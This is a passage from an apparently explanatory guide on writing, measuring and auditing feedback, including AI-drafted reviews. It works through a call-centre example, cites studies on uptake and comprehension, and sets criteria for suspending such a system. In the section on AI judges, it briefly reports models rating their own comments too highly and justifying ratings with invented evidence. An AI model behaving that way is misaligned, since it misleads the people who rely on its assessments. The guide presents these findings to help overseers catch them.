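> Leila, your June calls did not meet the confirmation standard. You skipped the read-back in 12 of 40 randomly chosen calls, or 30%, and the limit is 10%. Your rate for the whole month could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%, all of which is over the limit. The read-back is the last chance to catch a wrong address before a parcel leaves. In 9 of the 12 calls, you saved a new address without repeating it. On 11 June, at 3:20 in the recording, you could have asked, "So that's 14 Mill Lane, is that right?" From today, please read each change back before you press Save. You met this standard in March, when you missed 3 calls out of 40. Your opening questions are working well, so please keep those as they are. You identified the caller's problem in 38 of the 40 calls. This result takes $60 off your June bonus but does not start a disciplinary process. Dana Ruiz has listened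 to all 12 calls and will go through two of them with you on Tuesday at 10. You can hear all 40 here. If we have counted a call wrongly, or something made the read-back difficult, you can tell Dana or use this form by 20 July.

These are the differences:

| Part of the review | Flattering | Harsh | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Missing, so Leila will think she passed | Present, but with no standard to compare it with | In the first sentence, with the limit |
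| Figures | None | "Over a third" is too high, and "always" is false | The count, the sample size and the range |
| Cause | Not mentioned | Guesses about her character and training | No guess, and an invitation to explain |
| Praise | Would fit any agent | None | Names a habit to keep, with a count |
| Next step | "Where possible" makes a rule optional | "Stop" gives her nothing to practise | A moment in the call and words to use |
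| Assurance | Claims to know what she cares about | None | Her own result from March |
| Consequence | Hidden until she sees her pay | A vague threat | The amount, and what will not happen |
| Help and challenge | None | None | A meeting, the recordings and a form |

The sound version is kinder than the flattering one, even though it contains bad news about money, because Leila learns of the problem while she can still protect her July bonus. It is also the longest version. To shorten it, the company could move the range to a linked page, but the limit and the consequence would have to stay.

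An AI could draft nearly all of it from the call records, the rubric and the pay rules, but Dana has to confirm her own part.

### When the recipient is upset, disputes the facts or may lose her job

Some people respond to criticism by blaming the supervisor, while others feel ashamed. If Leila starts to cry in the meeting, Dana should stop adding points, offer a break and ask whether Leila would rather continue another day. Dana can move the deadline for objections, but she shouldn't take back the result to make Leila feel better, because she would have to deliver it again later. Leila needs only one clear next step that day.

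An AI that delivers feedback in a chat should stop coaching if the recipient seems distressed, and offer a conversation with a named person at a set time. If the recipient mentions self-harm, the system should drop the feedback, give local emergency and crisis contacts at once, and alert someone whom the organisation has chosen and trained in advance. An organisation that can't provide these staff shouldn't let an AI deliver serious bad news.

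If Leila disputes the facts, Dana should play the recordings before discussing anything else. Arguing about her attitude while the count is in doubt would be unfair, and an AI shouldn't answer by repeating its score more gently. The corrections may or may not change the verdict:

| Misses that turn out to be wrong | Corrected result | 95% interval | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of the 12 | 9 of 40, or 22.5% | About 12% to 38% | Still over the limit |
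| 6 of the 12 | 6 of 40, or 15% | About 7% to 29% | She may have met the standard |

In the second case, Dana should withdraw the verdict and the deduction, and sample more calls if the answer matters. She should also thank Leila for finding the errors, since other agents may have lost money because of them.

If a review could lead to dismissal, the manager who decides should give the employee the result face to face, or by video if they work apart. Before any decision, the employee needs to know in plain words that her job is at risk, what she must change and by when, and have a real chance to respond. The employer should get advice on local law, which may give her the right to bring someone to the meeting.

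Once an employer has decided to dismiss an employee, telling her "I know you can reach this standard" would be cruel, because she will get no chance to try. The manager should give the decision in the first minute, followed by the main reason, her last day, her final pay and how to appeal. The manager should leave out coaching tips and any compliment that could make her wonder whether she is keeping her job.

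## Checking whether the feedback helped

Leila's review gave her a verdict, a reason and a next step, but the company won't know whether it worked until someone listens to her July calls. It can find out sooner what she changed, or what she thinks the review said. These are the main measures, with the most valuable first:

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Later performance | Whether the next piece of work is better | People may improve anyway, or only while the AI is helping |
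| Changes made in response | Whether people acted on the comments, and did so correctly | People may copy an answer or follow bad advice |
| Restating the verdict | Whether people know how good the work was and what to fix | People can correctly understand a wrong verdict |
| Successful appeals | How often a recipient proved a result wrong | Hardly anyone appeals against undeserved praise |
| Satisfaction | Whether people liked the feedback | Flattery raises it |

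Later performance should mean performance on new work that people do without the AI's help. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Zhou and colleagues with 257 programming students. Those who got GPT-4's comments on their errors during the first half of each module scored slightly higher and got stuck less often. Almost all of this advantage disappeared when the comments stopped for the second half.

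Showing that feedback caused an improvement also requires a comparison group. If the company reviews only the agents with the worst June results, some of them will have had an unlucky month, so the group's July figures will look better on average even if nobody reads the reviews.

### Whether people act on the comments

One of the largest trials of whether people act on feedback took place at ICLR 2025, a major AI conference, where researchers received feedback on their reviews of papers. For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built a system on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that checked the reviews for vague criticism, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system sent private suggestions, which the reviewer knew came from an LLM and could ignore. One reviewer had asked how a method performed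 on Llama. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

The researchers randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which all, half or none of the reviews would get suggestions. That put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. In the feedback group, 18,946 reviews got suggestions. The system classified 2,692 as needing none, and its suggestions for the other 829 failed automatic quality tests.

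Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that got suggestions and 9.4% of those in the control group. Without a control group, the organisers might have credited the AI with all the updates. The 17-point difference slightly overstates the effect, because it leaves out reviews that were assigned to get suggestions but didn't. If reviewers updated none of those, the rate for the whole feedback group would be 22.4%, still 13 points above the control group.

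For review length, the researchers compared the full groups. Reviews grew by an average of 21 words in the feedback group and 7 in the control group. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, the organisers' blog post, says that including reviewers who ignored the suggestions can dilute the effect. But leaving them out would be worse, because reviewers who choose to revise may be more diligent to begin with.

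Reviewers took up about 17.5% of the suggestions (12,222 of 69,836), as counted by the same Claude model that the system ran on. Two AI researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. The 100 cases came from reviewers who had taken up more than 60% of their suggestions, so they don't represent the average review. The trial also didn't measure whether the papers' authors understood the revised reviews better or improved their papers more.

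An employer or school can copy the random assignment and the control group, and have people check a sample of the changes. They should check both whether each change was made and whether it was correct. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) did both for 10,235 submissions from Berkeley programming students, using an LLM to compare each sentence of feedback with the student's next version. With the newer of two GPT-4 tutors, students acted on 81–86% of the sentences, depending on the assignment, but correctly applied only 52–56% of those.

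With the older tutor, students applied the advice correctly 68% of the time when the feedback gave away the answer and 51% when it didn't. Niousha and colleagues suspect the students were copying the answer. The study also had no group without feedback, and the students could see which tests their code had failed, so they would have made some of the changes anyway.

Low uptake can mean that the advice is bad. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) cites a study in which students rejected more than 40% of an AI's comments on their academic writing but less than 20% of their instructors', without knowing the source of either. Someone should read a sample of the rejected comments before concluding that the recipients are stubborn.

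### How satisfaction can rise while accuracy falls

Employees' ratings of their feedback can rise while the feedback becomes less accurate. Suppose 100 employees get reviews, and 30 of them did work below the standard. Those who are told they passed rate the feedback 4.2 out of 5 on average, and those who are told they failed rate it 2.8. If every verdict is right, the overall average is 3.78. If a new version of the system wrongly passes 20 of the 30, the average rises to 4.06, while the share of correct verdicts falls from 100% to 80%. Successful appeals won't reveal the problem either, because the 20 have no reason to complain.

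People can also prefer feedback that teaches them less. In *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American college students practice tasks with feedback from GPT-5. One group first got encouragement and hints, and saw the answer only if they were still struggling. The other group got the answer and an explanation every time. The first group found the feedback more encouraging (4.39 against 3.95 out of 5) but scored lower on a test straight afterwards (10.40 against 11.24 out of 20, adjusted for earlier scores). Delaying the answer may have led to more guessing. The encouragement itself probably didn't lower the scores, since students who felt more encouraged tended to score higher.

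Ratings also come only from people who choose to give them. The Berkeley students rated the feedback on about 38% of their submissions, and their ratings were only weakly related to whether they had used the advice. Satisfaction surveys are still worth running because a sudden drop in scores may point to a rude or broken system, but a high score doesn't show that the feedback helps.

### A two-question comprehension check

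A comprehension check is quick enough to run in every round of feedback. After reading the text, and before discussing it with anyone, the recipient answers two questions:

1. What rating does this text imply for your work?
2. What should you fix first?

Someone then compares the answers with the recorded rating and the most serious fault. The organisation should record that fault before anyone drafts the text, so that nobody can change the record to match the answers. The first question is about what the text implies, because an employee may understand a verdict and still disagree with it. If the text states the rating outright, nearly everyone should answer it correctly, and wrong answers suggest that the rest of the text contradicts the rating.

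The results need splitting by verdict. Here are some invented answers from 100 employees:

| Recorded rating | Thought "below" | Thought "meets" | Thought "exceeds" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below standard (20 people) | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Meets standard (60 people) | 3 | 45 | 12 |
| Exceeds standard (20 people) | 0 | 5 | 15 |

Overall, 68% of people answered correctly, only 8 percentage points more than if they had all guessed "meets". Of the 20 people whose work fell short, 12 thought it was good enough. Most of the wrong answers were too favorable, so the text is probably too soft.

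The form should state that it tests the feedback text and that wrong answers won't count against anyone. Anyone who misreads a failing verdict should be told what the verdict was that same day. The check can't show whether the verdict was right, so people still need to re-score some of the work.

### Why an AI judge can't replace the check

Asking an LLM what rating each text implies would be easier, and it's a reasonable way to catch contradictions before sending anything, but it can't show what the recipient understood. A new employee may not know that "a good attempt" means a middling result, even if an LLM interprets the phrase correctly.

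AI judges also tend to favour AI feedback. Chen and colleagues collected 90 comments from OpenAI's o1 and 270 from nine teaching assistants, all on students' explanations of short pieces of code. Three researchers scored the comments out of 10 without knowing who had written them, and o1 scored them too. o1 rated its own comments higher than the researchers did, and the teaching assistants' comments lower.

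The researchers also preferred o1's comments on average (8.5 against about 7.9), so o1 exaggerated a real difference. But it was poor at telling good assistants from weaker ones. It rated two assistants about equally, although the researchers gave them averages of 9.6 and 7.0. o1 dates from 2024, and newer models may judge better. But using a different model as the judge may not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that LLMs favor text that is predictable to them, and similar text will be predictable to models with similar training.

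LLMs are also unreliable substitutes for learners in judging feedback. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' ratings of feedback on biology questions with those of 321 Japanese high-school students. The models rated long, detailed comments higher than the students did. GPT-5's rating differed from the students' by at least one point on a three-point scale in 65 cases, and was higher in all of them. In 29 of those cases, the feedback had been written to cover everything needed for the answer.

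For individual students, the correlation between real and simulated ratings was only about 0.1 for many models. It rose to 0.48 at best when the models saw six of the student's other ratings. Some models also justified their ratings with invented evidence, such as a match with "the teacher's explanation", when they had seen no explanation.

Special training may make AI judges more useful. In *FeedEval*, Chu, Kim and Yi (2026) trained small models to judge whether essay feedback is specific, helpful and valid, and they report that the models agreed closely with education experts. Such a judge could reject vague drafts before a teacher reads them. But the researchers used small LLMs in place of students to test whether the better feedback led to better revisions, so the test doesn't show what real students would do.

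### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 60% of recipients currently answer both questions correctly, and an employer hopes that a new version of the text will raise this to 75%. It assigns recipients at random to the old or new version, with the same verdict and the same facts in both. The number needed is roughly:

recipients per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149

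So the employer needs about 150 people per version, or 300 in all. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, so the trial has a 5% chance of finding a difference if the versions are equally clear. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, so the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

If a fifth of people won't answer, the employer should invite about 190 per version. It should also compare response rates, because people upset by one version may be less likely to reply. If whole teams get the same version, the trial needs more people, since colleagues with the same manager tend to give similar answers.

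If 90 of 150 people understand the old version and 113 of 150 understand the new one, the difference is about 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 26. The new version is probably better, but the gain could be small. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take nearly 1,500 people per version.

A firm with 40 employees can't run a useful trial of this kind. With 20 people per version, it could reliably detect only a rise from 60% to well over 90%. It would learn more by asking each employee the two questions and rewriting whatever they misread.

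### Slower harms

Some problems appear only when many people have used a system for months. One is that everyone's feedback starts to sound the same. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, compared six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 61 experienced American teachers who had written 3,021 comments on student essays. On a standard measure of shared wording, the models' comments were 45–98% more alike than the teachers'. The type of advice differed too:

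| Type of comment (a comment can be more than one) | Teachers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a mechanical fix | 48% | 73% |
| Corrects the text directly | 25% | 56% |
| Gives a command | 47% | 73% |

The models rarely asked students to connect ideas or judge their own writing. Prompting them for more variety mostly changed the wording and left the types of comment largely the same.

The study compared each model with a whole group of teachers. A single teacher may be just as repetitive as a model, so a student with only one teacher might notice little change. The loss of variety is greater across a school, where a student might otherwise hear about evidence from one teacher and structure from another. Advice can vary without being unfair, even though verdicts should be uniform. A school can count the types of comment each term and ask teachers to add one observation of their own. Nobody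 seems to have run the same comparison on managers' reviews, though the same risk seems likely.

People may also learn to write for the grader. If an AI gives higher marks for complex sentences, as three models did with British undergraduates' work, students have a reason to write them. To detect this, a school can have people mark a random sample of work each term without seeing the AI's scores. If the average AI score rises from 62 to 70 in a year while the human average rises from 62 to 63, students have probably learned how to raise the AI's scores.

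A model update can change the feedback. Before switching, the organisation should run both models on a fixed set of about 100 pieces of work that people have already scored, and compare their verdicts, the serious faults they find and how much they praise. If the old model changes only 4 pass-or-fail results when it scores the set twice, but the new model differs from it on 15, someone should read those 15 before any recipient gets feedback from the new model. Vendors sometimes update a model without notice, so it is worth running part of the set every week and recording the model version with each piece of feedback.

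### When to suspend the system

An organisation should decide before launch what would make it stop, because it is easy to explain away a bad result once everyone depends on the system. These conditions are suggestions:

- **Stop at once** if the system sends someone another person's result, if invented evidence affects pay or a final mark, or if the text contradicts the recorded verdict.
- **Stop until someone has investigated** if human re-scoring finds more errors than the agreed limit, if a test or audit finds that one group is getting worse feedback, or if later work is worse than in the comparison group.
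- **Stop until the tests are complete** if the model, prompt or rubric has changed.
- **Stop using the results for decisions** if reviewers no longer have time to check the evidence or answer appeals by the deadline.

The comprehension check needs a numerical limit that allows for chance. Suppose about 80% of recipients normally restate the verdict correctly, and the organisation checks 50 of them at random each month. It could suspend the system whenever 34 or fewer get it right. If the true rate is still 80%, that will happen in about 3% of months. If it has fallen to 60%, the organisation will have about a 90% chance of suspending the system in the first month.

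The person who can suspend the system shouldn't be someone whose bonus depends on its success. The organisation also needs a fallback, such as a short note from the manager with the verdict, the main reason and the next step. Pay decisions based on suspect results should wait. Before restarting, the organisation should fix the cause, repeat the test that failed, and correct any feedback it has sent since the last good check.
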